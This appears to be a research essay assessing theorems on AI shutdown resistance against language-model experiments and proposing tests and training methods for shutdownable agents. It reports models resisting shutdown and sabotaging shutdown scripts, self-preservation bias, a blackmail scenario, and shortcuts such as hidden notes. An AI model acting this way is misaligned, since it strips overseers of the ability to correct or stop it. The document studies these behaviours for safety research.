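*Instrumental Choices* covers seven goals, each with its own shortcut. For example, the agent with the audit can move tokens into a restricted reserve, and the agent with the support tickets can leave hidden notes. The results show that models sometimes take whatever shortcut suits the task. The convergence thesis is about agents using the same means for different goals, so a test of it would have to offer one means, such as disabling a shutdown, to agents with many different goals. Two tasks with shutdown controls are a very small sample for such a test.

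The general kind of convergence, as the post's author defined it, should also appear when self-preservation doesn't serve the assigned objective. Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues looked for this in *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026). They asked 23 models whether to replace an AI system with a newer one that scored better on average. Each model judged the same figures twice, once as the current system and once as the proposed replacement. For 13 of the 23 models, more than 40% of scenarios produced answers that favoured whichever system the model was playing. The rates ranged from 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 77.7% for a version of Grok 4 Fast.

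Random answers would not explain this pattern. A model that tossed a coin each time would favour its own side in both roles in 25% of scenarios, but it would vote against its own side just as often, and Migliarini and colleagues found this to be extremely rare. Narrow convergence doesn't explain the pattern either, because keeping the older system would not help to finish any assigned task.

The assigned roles themselves might explain the bias. A proposed replacement isn't running yet and has nothing to preserve, but the models also favoured it when assigned that role. A model that argues for whichever side the prompt gives it would get a high score without any interest in survival. The bias was also strongest when the newer system was less than two points better, when a person could reasonably argue for either choice.

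More reasoning reduced the bias. For gpt-oss-20b, the rate fell from 69.8% with little reasoning to 54.8% with a medium amount and 37.9% with a lot. In this test, more reasoning seems mostly to have helped the models notice which system was better, whereas the commenter on DeepMind's post had suggested that a model would only need to think harder to realise that self-preservation serves a wide range of goals.

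The commenter had also predicted that reinforcement learning on long tasks would strengthen instrumental reasoning. In *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) studied one small model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, during reinforcement learning that rewards answers a program can check, such as solutions to maths problems. They gave it the same 76 prompts at 16 points in its later training, covering shutdown evasion, self-copying, hiding unwanted behaviour and similar themes.

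| Stage of training | Responses with instrumental reasoning |
|---|---|
| After learning from example answers | 25.0% |
| After learning from preferences between answers | 38.2% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 200 | 46.1% |
| Reinforcement learning, final version | 11.8% |

The rate rose early in reinforcement learning and then fell to less than half its starting value. Preliminary results from a larger version of the model also show a fall, from 35.5% after the first stage to 22.4% at the end. Rewarding a model for success therefore doesn't always make it more likely to reason about survival or power.

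However, this is a weak test of the commenter's prediction. The model only wrote answers and had no shutdown to prevent. The two language models that judged the answers agreed on 69% of them on average but only 55% at the peak, so the peak's height is especially uncertain. A maths problem also ends as soon as the model answers, whereas the commenter was thinking of long tasks, in which an agent that shuts down halfway loses the reward for finishing.

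## Whether language models satisfy the theorems' conditions

A model can write about why survival is useful without meeting any condition of Thornley's theorems. To test the conditions, experimenters have to offer a model many choices and check whether its answers are consistent with one another. Several teams have done this, mostly with choices unrelated to shutdown.

Their results are only indirect evidence about behaviour at a shutdown button. Thornley states his conditions for all lotteries, but his proof of the First Theorem uses only a few instances of them, all involving the pressed outcome, the unpressed outcome and mixtures of the two. A model could have cyclic preferences among holidays and charities and still satisfy Transitivity in every instance the proof uses. It could also have consistent preferences about money but inconsistent ones about shutdown.

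### Choices between pairs

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, made the best-known case that models have coherent preferences. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or saving a child from a terminal illness, and asked 23 models which of two they preferred, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They asked each question repeatedly, with the outcomes in both orders, and fitted a score to each outcome.

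A model violates Transitivity if it prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. Mazeika and colleagues found that such cycles were rarer in more capable models and made up less than 1% of sampled triples in the largest. They also found that GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini ranked the options in much the same way across seven languages, with typing errors, with different labels for the options, and after long extracts from software projects.

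Option Set Independence requires that an agent's ranking of two options stay the same when other options are added or removed. Stability across wordings doesn't establish this, and an experiment that always offers two options can't test it. The closest evidence is the team's open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire. The largest models named their highest-scoring option a little over 60% of the time. The remaining answers could reflect noise, options the model didn't consider, or a ranking that depends on what else is available.

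Stating a preference is also different from acting on it. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) made 20 models carry out whichever task they chose. In one experiment, each model chose between two questions, mostly from Quora, and then had to answer the one it chose. More capable models produced fewer cycles in their choices (a correlation of −0.67). In a second experiment, which used tasks from various occupations, the researchers found no clear trend after excluding models that strongly favoured one position on the page.

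*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) tested whether a model's stated preferences affect its behaviour. It kept an open-ended task the same and changed only whether success would lead to something the model had ranked high or low. Wang and colleagues report that this had no reliable effect on performance. Thornley's framework treats preferences as whatever determines the agent's actions, so a ranking that appears only in answers to questionnaires doesn't count as a preference.

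### Ladders of better outcomes

The strongest evidence of instability comes from Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar's *Incoherent Values?* (2026). They took outcomes from Mazeika's list, wrote seven versions of each, from worst to best, and kept 100 of these "ladders" after checking that the order was clear. They then compared every rung with 30 statements from outside the ladder, 20 times each. A model that prefers rung 5 to rung 4 should choose rung 5 over an outside statement at least as often as it chooses rung 4.

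When the models compared two rungs directly, they chose the better one 97.3% of the time. But averaged across 16 model configurations, only 59.5% of the seven-rung sequences rose without a drop. The figures ranged from 10.1% for a model with no training beyond text prediction to 80.1% for Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning switched on. Larger models were not consistently better. Reasoning raised the standard GPT-5.4 from 41.3% to 58.6%, but GLM-4.5 fell from 79.5% to 70.7%.

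A large enough drop creates a cycle in which the model prefers rung 5 to rung 4, rung 4 to the outside statement, and the outside statement to rung 5. But the test is strict, because one small drop anywhere in a sequence counts as a failure. If the six steps were independent, a success rate of about 92% per step would produce the 59.5%.

The ladders are therefore easier to reconcile with Mazeika's results. Three outcomes drawn at random are usually very different, and a model with strong preferences between them is unlikely to form a cycle. Neighbouring rungs are much closer, and the outcomes at a shutdown button may be too, for instance the same job with or without its last few minutes. That would make the ladders the more relevant test. However, Ajayi and colleagues left out the outcomes about self-preservation because those already varied by degree. Consistency also depended heavily on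 the subject. With reasoning on, it averaged 89% for outcomes about life and species and 39% for those about personal freedom, so we can't infer a figure for shutdown.

Cycles could also arise if a model has more than one ranking. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) reports, as its title says, that several underlying rankings predict models' choices better than a single one. Suppose a model uses one of these three rankings in each run, with equal probability:

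- X above Y above Z
- Y above Z above X
- Z above X above Y

A model's choices can be transitive within every run but form a cycle when the runs are pooled. For example, across many runs, the model might choose X over Y two-thirds of the time, Y over Z two-thirds of the time, and Z over X two-thirds of the time. The First Theorem could still apply to each run separately, as long as the model's ranking stayed the same throughout that run.

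### The trouble with forced answers

Completeness, which only the Second and Third Theorems need, is harder to test. Mazeika and colleagues used decisiveness as a stand-in for it, and found that larger models gave more confident and consistent answers. But a model that has to answer "A" or "B" can't report a preferential gap even if it has one.

Allowing a third answer may not be enough. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) described a set of preferences to models and asked them to compare bundles that those preferences left incomparable. In a check with two models, they almost never gave the correct answer, "can't decide", although they correctly answered every matched question that had a definite answer. The questions were about preferences described in the prompt, not the models' own, but the results suggest that models tend to give a definite answer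 whether or not there is one.

When forced to choose between two options, some models answer "A" in whichever order the options appear. Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as a way of expressing indifference. For example, GPT-4o chose "A" in both orders when offered $3,000 or a car. It consistently chose the money when the sum was $10,000 and the car when it was $1,000.

This shows that GPT-4o's answers weren't meaningless, but it doesn't show that GPT-4o was indifferent. An increase of $7,000 could either overcome a preferential gap or tip an indifferent agent. An increase of a few dollars would be the informative test, because it is enough to tip an indifferent agent. If GPT-4o still answered "A" both ways and preferred more money to less, the Second Theorem implies that it would violate one of the theorem's conditions.

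Wang and colleagues offer another interpretation of position bias, counting the cycles it creates as incoherence, whatever the cause. The same tendency to answer "A" could therefore mean that a model satisfies all the conditions and is indifferent, that it violates Completeness, or that it violates Transitivity. The distinction matters for shutdown because Thornley hopes to use preferential gaps, which violate Completeness, to build agents that don't interfere with their shutdown buttons.

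### Looking ahead

The evidence is more favourable for Backward Induction. Mazeika and colleagues wrote 20 scenarios, each with two starting situations that could lead to either of two endings. One start might give a 70% chance of the good ending and the other only 20%. Larger models gave the starting situations scores that more closely matched those justified by the endings and their probabilities. This pattern disappeared when the researchers made the probabilities unrealistic, so the models seem to have been responding to what would plausibly follow.

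In Google DeepMind's shutdown experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro resisted an order that would interrupt its maths problems, but not one that came after it had submitted its answers. This also suggests that the model's choices depend on what would happen next, since otherwise it would probably have responded to both orders in the same way.

Models also seem to handle gambles roughly as Better Chances requires. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models valued a gamble closer to the average of its prizes. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) reports that every model it studied satisfied monotonicity, a closely related condition, and that preference cycles were rare. The Third Theorem also involves patience, and GPT-4o's choices between $1,000 now and other sums later implied that it gave later money considerable weight. This evidence all concerns stated preferences, but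 the conditions are minimal, and a model that violated them badly would be of little use as an agent.

### Points against shutdown

None of these studies establishes whether a model has a preference about being shut down. In *Beyond Mimicry*, Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025) tested this more directly. They told eight models to maximise their points by choosing 1, 2 or 3, each worth that many points, but said that choosing 3 would also lead to a shutdown with a severity from 0 to 10. They ran each prompt 50 times at each severity level, and repeated the game with deletion, human oversight and three other consequences in place of shutdown.

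Only five of the 48 combinations of model and consequence (10.4%) were classified as showing meaningful coherence, and none of the five involved shutdown. No trade-off was found in 26 combinations (54.2%).

The second figure is weak evidence of incoherence. A model that cares only about points will choose 3 every time, and its preferences will be complete and transitive. Claude Opus 4.1 never varied its response to shutdown, but it avoided deletion at any severity above zero. An agent that minds deletion and is indifferent to shutdown would have consistent preferences like these.

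The results for shutdown itself differed widely.

| Model | Severity at which the fitted chance of choosing 3 falls to half |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.0 |
| GPT-5 | 12.3 (beyond the scale) |
| GPT-4o | −5.6 (below the scale) |

GPT-4o's result is the hardest to reconcile with a coherent preference. Its fitted curve implies that it chose 3 only about 10% of the time even at severity 0, the control condition with no shutdown to avoid. It usually gave up a point for no benefit, perhaps because it reacted to the word "shutdown" without considering the number.

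Mikaelson and colleagues also tested whether models avoided these consequences only to earn more points later. They added a sentence to the prompt saying that this was the final round, which should have removed that reason. The models' responses did not consistently match the prediction. However, the original prompt had never promised another round, so the added sentence may have changed less than intended.

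### Resistance in some runs but not others

According to the First Theorem, an agent that prefers to stay on will *reliably* choose Prevent. Yet under one of Palisade's prompts, Grok 4 resisted shutdown in only 67% of runs. The other 33% are a problem for the theorem because the model and prompt were the same. Variation between prompts is consistent with the theorem, since a new instruction changes the outcomes that the agent is comparing.

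One explanation is that the model violates an assumption. The likeliest candidate is not one of the six conditions but something Thornley builds into his framework, which is that an agent never takes an action when it strictly prefers another. Language models usually pick each piece of text at random, with better odds for the likelier pieces. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* shows that when a model states its choice in a single piece of text, this procedure is identical to a standard economic model of noisy choice. With two options, and scores measured in suitable units, the model chooses Prevent over Leave with probability

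$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-d}}, \qquad d = (g-f)(u-p),$$

where $u$ and $p$ are its scores for the unpressed and pressed outcomes, and $g$ and $f$ are the chances of a press under Leave and Prevent.

Suppose $u$ exceeds $p$ by 5. If tampering lowers the chance of a press from 50% to 10%, then $d=2$ and the model tampers in 88% of runs. If tampering lowers it only to 30%, then $d=1$ and the model tampers in 73% of runs. Thornley's agent would tamper every time in both cases. A noisy agent that prefers to stay on would still tamper more often than not. Grok 4's 67% is therefore compatible with such a preference, but o3's 2% under a similar prompt is not. The calculation is only a rough guide to real agents, which may write a page of reasoning before they act.

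Another explanation is that the model has no strict preference. Thornley's framework then allows it to take either action and doesn't predict how often it will take each, so any rate would fit. But if the model satisfies Completeness, it must be exactly indifferent, and even a slight change in what is at stake should push the rate to 0% or 100%. Telling Grok 4 to allow the shutdown even if it interfered with the task was more than a slight change, but its rate of resistance fell only from 72% to 67%. A preferential gap could persist through a change like this. Noisy choice could also explain the small drop, if the model gave the added words little weight.

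The remaining possibility is that the model's preferences are stable but its beliefs differ between runs. In each run, the model generates new reasoning, and its later behavior depends partly on that reasoning. In some runs, Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning suggested that the shutdown message might be part of a puzzle, and in others it didn't. An agent could satisfy every condition of the theorems and still resist in runs where it took the message for a puzzle and comply in runs where it took the message for an order.

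Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, provide a way to examine whether language models satisfy the theorems' conditions. They gave four models descriptions of patients and asked them to diagnose an illness, rule it out or defer the decision. In separate sessions, they asked the models how probable the illness was. They then estimated how heavily each model would have to weigh each kind of error to explain its decisions.

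The stated beliefs and estimated preferences together accounted for 61% to 82% of each model's decisions. When the researchers put the model's own earlier probability into the prompt, the figure rose to between 85% and 100%. Much of the apparent inconsistency therefore disappeared once the prompt settled the question of belief. (The researchers estimated the preferences from the same decisions, so these figures measure how well the decisions fit together, not how well anyone could have predicted them.)

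But stating the probability, which was meant to fix the models' beliefs, also changed their estimated preferences, making them behave as if deferring were worse than before. If a model's own reasoning has the same effect, runs that differ in belief may also differ in preference, and there may be no single preference for the First Theorem to apply to. When experimenters report only a rate for each prompt, we can't tell these explanations apart.

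### What a request changes

Of the theorems' conditions, instruction-following models seem least likely to satisfy Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation. As Thorstad's dog example suggests, a request can change what an agent prefers. The First Theorem describes *unconditional* preferences, but an agent that people have asked to shut down will act on its preferences *given* that request. If it cares about what people want, it will not be indifferent between obeying and defying them.

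The request is also evidence that the agent's work may be harmful. Suppose an agent values carrying on at 10 if its work is harmless and −100 if it is harmful, and values shutting down at 0. It prefers to carry on as long as it thinks the chance of harm is below 1 in 11, or about 9%. A request that raises its estimate from 5% to 20% would therefore make it prefer to shut down. If the worst result were a faulty spreadsheet, worth −5, the agent would prefer to shut down only if it thought the chance of a fault was above two-thirds. In ordinary work, Thorstad's argument therefore relies mainly on respect for the request.

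Thornley would probably reply as he does to proposals for training an aversion to tampering, that such respect may be too weak or too narrow to rely on. We can express the worry about strength in the same terms as before. If defying a request lowers the agent's score by $r$, the agent leaves the button alone only when

$$r > (g-f)(u-p).$$

Suppose tampering lowers the chance of a button press from 90% to 10%, and finishing the job is worth 10 more to the agent than stopping. An agent whose respect for requests is worth $r=12$ leaves the button alone, because tampering gains it only 8. If it later takes on a job worth 100 more than stopping, tampering gains it 80, which is more than $r$, so it tampers.

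The worry about narrowness applies to Thorstad's model in a way that he doesn't discuss. In his model, the request comes before the agent can interfere. An agent that respects requests but is willing to prevent them could hide a problem or mislead its operators so that they never ask it to stop. It would not have disobeyed any request, and it would never receive the information that a request carries. Thorstad's version of the shutdown problem requires agents not to prevent requests, but the argument from his model doesn't show that they would meet that requirement.

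The evidence from existing models favours Thorstad's view that requests matter and Thornley's view that we can't depend on them. A sentence asking models to allow shutdown removed nearly all of the resistance from o3 and GPT-5, but much less of it from Grok 4. We don't know why the sentence worked. It may have made the models averse to tampering, in which case they violate one of the theorem's six conditions. Or it may have made them prefer that the shutdown go ahead, in which case they could satisfy all six. In both cases, the theorem no longer predicts that they will try to prevent shutdown.

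### Whether the experiments contain Thornley's choice

The First Theorem applies only in a shutdown-influencing state, where the agent's options differ in how likely the shutdown button is to be pressed and in nothing else that affects the future. None of the main experiments reproduces these conditions exactly.

| Experiment | Main difference from Thornley's setting |
|---|---|
| Palisade's maths problems | Tampering takes extra commands, and the model's own next request triggers the shutdown |
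| The blackmail scenario | Preventing the shutdown also threatens the supervisor |
| *ShutdownMod* | The order has already arrived, and the model can still refuse it |
| *Beyond Mimicry* | Avoiding the shutdown gives up a point |

The blackmail scenario is the furthest from a clean test of shutdown prevention. A model that strongly prefers to stay on may still refuse to blackmail anyone, so its refusal is little evidence about its preference about shutdown. *Beyond Mimicry* is closer to the trade-offs in the Third Theorem and can help show what a model prefers, but it gives the model no shutdown button to tamper with.

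Palisade's experiment comes closest to meeting the theorems' conditions. Editing a script takes a command or two, so the effort is unlikely to outweigh a substantial preference for finishing. If the model leaves the script alone and requests the next problem, shutdown is certain, so no action could make it more likely. The model thus has no Cause option, but the half of the theorem about Prevent doesn't need one. A more important difference from the theorem's setup is that the model can avoid both shutdown and tampering if it stops requesting problems. Gemini sometimes did something like this, saving its results or submitting its answers early. A run without sabotage is therefore evidence against the theorem's prediction only if the model triggered the shutdown.

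Instructing the model to allow the shutdown moves the test further from the First Theorem's conditions, because tampering then disobeys the user as well as changing whether the shutdown happens. If the model dislikes disobedience for its own sake, it violates Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation. If it expects the user to reject its work for tampering, the setting differs from the theorem's, because tampering makes the unpressed outcome worse. The version without the instruction avoids both complications and is the fairest of these tests of the First Theorem. In that version, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 resisted about nine times in ten.

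Whether the theorem applies depends on the probabilities the model itself assigns. If a model suspects that the shutdown message is part of a puzzle, it may think that disabling the script is how to reach the next problem. It would then not see itself as choosing whether to be shut down, and the theorem implies nothing about what it will do.

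## Experimental results that would bear on the theorems

We would learn little about the theorems from another experiment in which an agent kept working on an unfinished task after an order to stop. We would expect some resistance there whether the agent prefers to stay on, doubts that the order takes priority, or is playing the role of a threatened machine.

Running the same scenarios more often wouldn't help much. *ShutdownMod* drew its 63,000 trials from only 150 tasks and coding sessions, and Biyani and colleagues resampled whole tasks or sessions to calculate their margins of error. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found that their two Gemini models took shortcuts 14.8 percentage points more often than the other eight models. When they allowed for having only seven tasks, the 95% interval ran from 5.2 to 26.6 points, and more runs of those tasks would hardly narrow it.

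Many cases of resistance also contain too little behaviour to interpret. When Biyani's team gave the models no way to check the order, 385 of the 502 non-compliant responses neither postponed the shutdown nor refused it. The model just carried on with the task, which is compatible with all three explanations. We would learn more from situations in which the explanations predict different actions.

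### Agents that would rather be off

The First Theorem predicts an agent's action at the button from its preference about being shut down. To test it, we need to measure that preference separately from the action and then see whether the agent acts as predicted.

Suppose an agent manages a budget and scores one point for every credit left at the end of the day. Running the agent uses credits, and its remaining work earns some. In one version of the prompt, the work earns more credits than running the agent uses, so the agent scores higher by staying on. In the other, the work earns fewer, so the agent scores higher if someone shuts it down at noon. The two versions are otherwise identical.

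With no shutdown button in the scene, we first ask the agent to choose between a schedule that ends at noon and one that ends at six. In a fresh session, we let it set the chance that the button is pressed at noon to 10%, 50% or 90%, without giving anything up. The explanations then predict different results.

| Agent's measured preference | First Theorem | Unclear instructions | Imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
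| To stay on | Chooses 10% | Same choice in both versions | Chooses 10% if the scene resembles a story |
| To be off | Chooses 90% | Same choice in both versions | Chooses 10% or leaves the setting alone |

The second row is the important one because it can help rule out two other explanations for the agent's behavior. An agent that is unsure whether it may change the setting should be equally unsure in both versions, and an agent imitating HAL has no reason to cause its own shutdown.

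Agents that seek shutdown are possible in theory. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) describes a 2016 model in which the agent shuts down immediately if it can. But experimenters have hardly looked for this behaviour in language models. The points game that Mikaelson and colleagues devised could help measure a preference for shutdown, although its prompt describes an interval of shutdown, after which the model presumably comes back.

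If agents that prefer to be off did choose 90%, that would be good evidence that their preferences guide what they do at the button. It would not distinguish the theorem from the informal argument, which also implies that a chess robot that could win only by being switched off would want someone to switch it off. We could distinguish them by shrinking the difference between the outcomes to a single credit. The theorem predicts that the agent will still use the setting every time, but the informal argument doesn't establish how small an advantage is enough.

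Suppose instead that an agent reliably picked the noon schedule but left the setting alone. If it understood the setting, it must violate either one of the theorem's conditions or the assumption that agents never take an action they like less than another. We could then offer it two ways of reaching the same chance of the button being pressed, only one of which involves tampering. If it preferred the way without tampering, that would show that it violates Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation. If agents that prefer to be off tried to prevent the press, imitation would become a much more plausible explanation.

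### What an agent will give up to tamper

The Third Theorem implies that more patient agents will make larger sacrifices to influence their shutdown. We can test this by increasing the sacrifice that tampering requires until the agent stops tampering, and comparing this limit across agents with different degrees of patience.

Take the fact-finding agent again, and suppose that it expects someone to shut it down after the first step. By giving up $c$ facts in the first step, it can get an 80% chance of running for a second step, in which it would find 101 facts. If it values a fact in the second step at $\gamma$ times a fact in the first, it tampers when

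$$c < 0.8 \times \gamma \times 101.$$

| Patience ($\gamma$) | Most facts it will give up |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 16 |
| 0.5 | 40 |
| 0.9 | 72 |

These figures assume that the agent maximises its expected number of facts, discounted for delay. The theorem does not require this assumption, and implies only that the limit is higher for more patient agents.

Developers can make reinforcement-learning agents more or less patient by changing how steeply the reward falls with delay. With a language model, we would have to measure patience, for example by having it choose between a smaller result now and a larger one later in tasks that don't mention shutdown.

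Unclear instructions give us no reason to expect a connection between this measurement and the limit. Imitation doesn't either, since a character in a thriller may give up everything to survive. The theorem also predicts that an agent that expects to do badly later will give up more to be shut down if it is more patient, which is even harder to explain by unclear instructions or imitation.

Patient agents may tamper more simply because they are better at the planning it requires. The experiment should therefore include a version in which the agent gives up nothing by tampering. In the example, even the agent with $\gamma = 0.2$ should tamper in that version. If it doesn't, it may not have worked out how, and its failure to tamper when tampering requires a sacrifice is no evidence about its patience.

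If the limit didn't rise with patience, the agent might be patient about money or test scores but not about its work. Or it might refuse to tamper at all, in which case it must violate Pareto Indifference or another of the theorem's conditions.

### Many goals and one off switch

To test the counting theorems, we need agents with many different goals and the same opportunity to avoid shutdown. Shutdown should serve some of these goals, such as leaving as much computing time as possible for other users.

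We could assign the goals in the prompt by giving a model random scores for shutdown and for each of $n$ other end states. If the model goes for the highest score, it will avoid shutdown in about $n/(n+1)$ of the cases, but this would show only that it can follow the scores, since the fraction follows from how we assigned them. Cases where the model resists shutdown even though shutdown has the highest score would be more useful, because they would show that it is not pursuing the goal we gave it. Imitation or a habit of finishing tasks would then be a better explanation.

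Biyani and colleagues acknowledge a related limitation of their experiment, which tested only goals that the models received in context. They suggest testing models that choose their own goals, as well as "model organisms", which researchers train to have a known flaw. Agents pursuing misaligned goals learned in training may resist shutdown more.

Goals from training are also what Krakovna and Kramar had in mind. To test their assumption that training is equally likely to produce any compatible goal, we could train many agents, put each in an unfamiliar place with a way to shut down, and change the number of alternatives. Suppose that training makes each goal arrangement that favours shutdown $w$ times as likely as each of the others. The share of agents that avoid shutdown is then $n/(n+w)$, so the odds of avoiding it are

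$$\frac{n}{w},$$

and doubling the number of alternatives doubles the odds. Krakovna and Kramar's assumption is the case $w=1$. Thorstad would expect agents that have learned to honour shutdown requests to go on honouring them, however many alternatives there are.

| Alternatives to shutdown | Equal likelihood ($w=1$) | Training favours shutdown ($w=27$) | A learned rule, broken 10% of the time |
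|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 75% | 10% | 10% |
| 30 | 97% | 53% | 10% |
| 300 | 99.7% | 92% | 10% |

We couldn't distinguish the last two columns with three alternatives, but we easily could with 300. If unclear instructions or imitation explained the resistance, we would have no reason to expect the odds to grow in proportion to the number of alternatives, though a longer list might distract a model from the order to stop.

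A flat result would leave the counting theorems true but show that the number of possible goals is a poor predictor of what training produces. The test would be easier to run with small agents in artificial worlds than with language models, because it is hard to find a situation unlike anything in a language model's training.

### Training agents to lack a preference

The most constructive test is to build a competent agent that does not interfere with its shutdown button, and then find out which of the theorems' conditions it violates. In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) proposes training such an agent to have Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST). A POST agent prefers a good run to a bad run of the same length, but has no preference between runs of different lengths.

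He proves that POST, together with some other conditions, implies Neutrality, which roughly means that the agent never sacrifices anything to make one run length more likely than another. Suppose an agent could raise its chance of a long run, but its work would be slightly worse whether the run turned out long or short. The agent declines, because it has no preference between the lengths and so the better chance of a long run doesn't make up for the worse work.

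*Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (Thornley, Roman and colleagues, 2024) introduced a reward for training such agents and tested it on very simple ones. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) extended the work to neural networks and language models. In this research, an agent *prefers* one option to another if it always chooses the first, and *lacks a preference* if it chooses between them at random.

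The agent plays the same small game many times, and in each round it can choose a short or a long run. It collects coins, and its reward for a coin worth $c$ is

$$\lambda^{\,n-\frac{i-1}{k}} \times \frac{c}{m}.$$

Here $i$ is the round number, $k$ is the number of lengths available, $n$ is how many times the agent has already chosen its current length, and $m$ is the most it could collect in a run of that length. The constant $\lambda$ lies between 0 and 1.

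Dividing by $m$ gives the best short run and the best long run the same initial reward, even if the long run contains far more coins. The first factor lowers the reward for a length that the agent has chosen too often. Suppose $\lambda$ is 0.8 and the agent has chosen the long run in each of the first four rounds. In the fifth, the best long run earns 0.64 and the best short run earns 1.56.

The rounds look identical to the agent, so it can't deliberately alternate between short and long runs. Its best policy is to choose a length at random and then collect as many coins as it can. Over 32 rounds, an agent that always took the best long run would earn about 9.2 in total, while one that tossed a fair coin between the best short and best long runs would earn about 35.3 on average.

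### Two scores

Cullen and colleagues measured the agents with two scores. The Neutrality score is the entropy of the agent's choice of length,

$$-\sum_l P(l)\log_2 P(l),$$

where $P(l)$ is the probability that the run has length $l$. With two lengths, it is 0 if the agent always chooses the same one and 1 if it chooses each half the time. The Usefulness score is

$$\sum_l P(l)\,\frac{E(C \mid l)}{\max E(C \mid l)},$$

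where $E(C \mid l)$ is the average number of coins the agent collects in runs of length $l$, and the denominator is the highest average that any policy could achieve at that length.

The reinforcement-learning agents moved around small grids containing coins, walls and a button that delayed shutdown. Cullen and colleagues trained them with two standard algorithms, PPO and A2C, and then tested them in grids they hadn't seen. The "default" agents received a reward for each coin.

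| Agent | Usefulness | Neutrality |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, default | 0.667 | 0.000 |
| PPO, new reward | 0.742 | 0.747 |
| A2C, default | 0.635 | 0.000 |
| A2C, new reward | 0.742 | 0.769 |

An agent that chose one length about 79% of the time in every grid would get a Neutrality score of 0.75, so these agents were still some way from choosing evenly. Their higher Usefulness surprised Cullen and colleagues. The default agents had done better in the training grids, and the researchers suggest that choosing at random kept the other agents from fitting those grids too closely.

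The first language model was Llama-3.2-3B, which answered multiple-choice questions about similar games. On 1,000 test questions, the default version chose the best long run every time. The version trained with the new reward chose the best long run 436 times and the best short run the other 564 times. It scored 1.000 for Usefulness and 0.966 for Neutrality.

These choices look like preferential gaps rather than exact indifference. The coin values varied between questions, so an indifferent agent should have chosen the long run every time in some questions and the short run every time in others. The high average Neutrality score means the trained model split its choices almost evenly between the two in most questions.

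### Transfer to choices about shutdown

A model that chooses evenly between run lengths might still interfere with a shutdown button. In a further test, the first Llama model could raise its expected reward by influencing a human overseer. The default version did so 91% of the time, and the trained version 47%.

The fall is large but ambiguous. An agent that satisfied the Neutrality condition would never influence the overseer, whereas one that had merely learned to answer at random would do so about half the time. The trained model's rate was much closer to half than to zero.

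A revised version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* deals with this problem by using two larger models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and replacing the games with ordinary jobs. In one training question, the model writes a policy memo for a think tank. It can keep the default shutdown time and produce a memo that scores 7 or 6, or request extra time and produce one that scores 10 or 8. After training, both models split their choices almost evenly between the best short run and the best long run in kinds of job that the training hadn't included.

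The team then gave the models questions in which they could pay to change when shutdown was likely to happen. In one, the model is drafting a speech for a mayor. It has a 60% chance of an early shutdown, with a draft that scores 4, and a 40% chance of a late one, with a draft that scores 9. It can reduce the chance of an early shutdown to 30%, but the effort lowers the scores to 3 and 8. The expected scores are

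$$\text{leave it: } 0.6\times4+0.4\times9=6.0 \qquad \text{pay: } 0.3\times3+0.7\times8=6.5.$$

A model that maximises its expected score should accept a worse draft in order to influence when it is shut down, but a model that satisfies the Neutrality condition should not, because its draft would be worse whenever the shutdown came.

| Model | Average probability of paying | Questions where paying was the likeliest answer |
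|---|---|---|
| Qwen, before training | 0.62 | 59% |
| Qwen, after training | 0.30 | 1% |
| Llama, before training | 0.42 | 53% |
| Llama, after training | 0.23 | 0% |

Random answering can't explain these results, since it would have moved both models towards 0.5. The models had trained only on choices between outcomes that were certain, so the behaviour transferred to a new kind of question, as Thornley had predicted. But the transfer was incomplete. If Qwen picked its answers according to these probabilities, as language models usually do, it would still give something up to influence its shutdown in three cases out of ten.

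The same questions could also test the Third Theorem if the team varied the number of points the model had to give up and measured its patience separately.

Three sets of control questions help identify what the models learned. In one set, influencing shutdown improved the work at every length, so even a neutral agent should do it, and Qwen tended to. When influencing shutdown made no difference to the quality of the work, Qwen was close to indifferent. Llama was reluctant to influence shutdown in both cases.

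Llama may therefore have learned something simpler, such as an aversion to interfering with shutdown or to any optional action. An aversion to interfering would violate Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation, and we would have to ask, as Thornley usually does, whether it is strong and general enough. So the same training may have led two models not to interfere with their shutdown for different reasons, a possibility that only the controls revealed.

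### The work such agents forgo

Thorstad objects that agents trained this way give up useful work. He compares them to a tax evader who reasons that they will be better off keeping the money whether or not they go to jail. The evader ignores that not paying makes jail more likely. Similarly, a perfectly neutral agent does its best at each run length but ignores that it could achieve more by choosing a longer run.

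For example, in one of the team's grids, the best coin within reach is worth 2 in a short run and 4 in a long one. An agent that always takes the long run collects 4, while a neutral agent collects 3 on average, and both get a perfect Usefulness score. If the better coin were worth 100, the averages would be 100 and 51. Thorstad points out that we can make the loss as large as we like by adding coins to the long run. With two lengths, the neutral agent still collects at least half of what is available, but with ten it might collect little more than a tenth.

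Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their Usefulness score differs from usefulness in the ordinary sense, and they say in the revised version that the expected number of coins would be a better match. They didn't use that measure because an agent could do well on it only by always choosing the long run, and so having the preference between lengths that the training is meant to remove. The high Usefulness scores therefore show that the agents are competent within a run of a given length, but not that an employer would get as much work out of them.

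Thornley replies that neutral agents can be useful in the ordinary sense too. They would behave roughly like agents that try to do as well as possible but are certain that they can't affect when they will be shut down. Such an agent would work on a report, allowing for the chance that someone will interrupt it, rather than choose at random whether to finish. The random choice arises only when the agent can decide for certain how long to run, and in most jobs people would decide that. The team hasn't tested this yet and lists it as future work.

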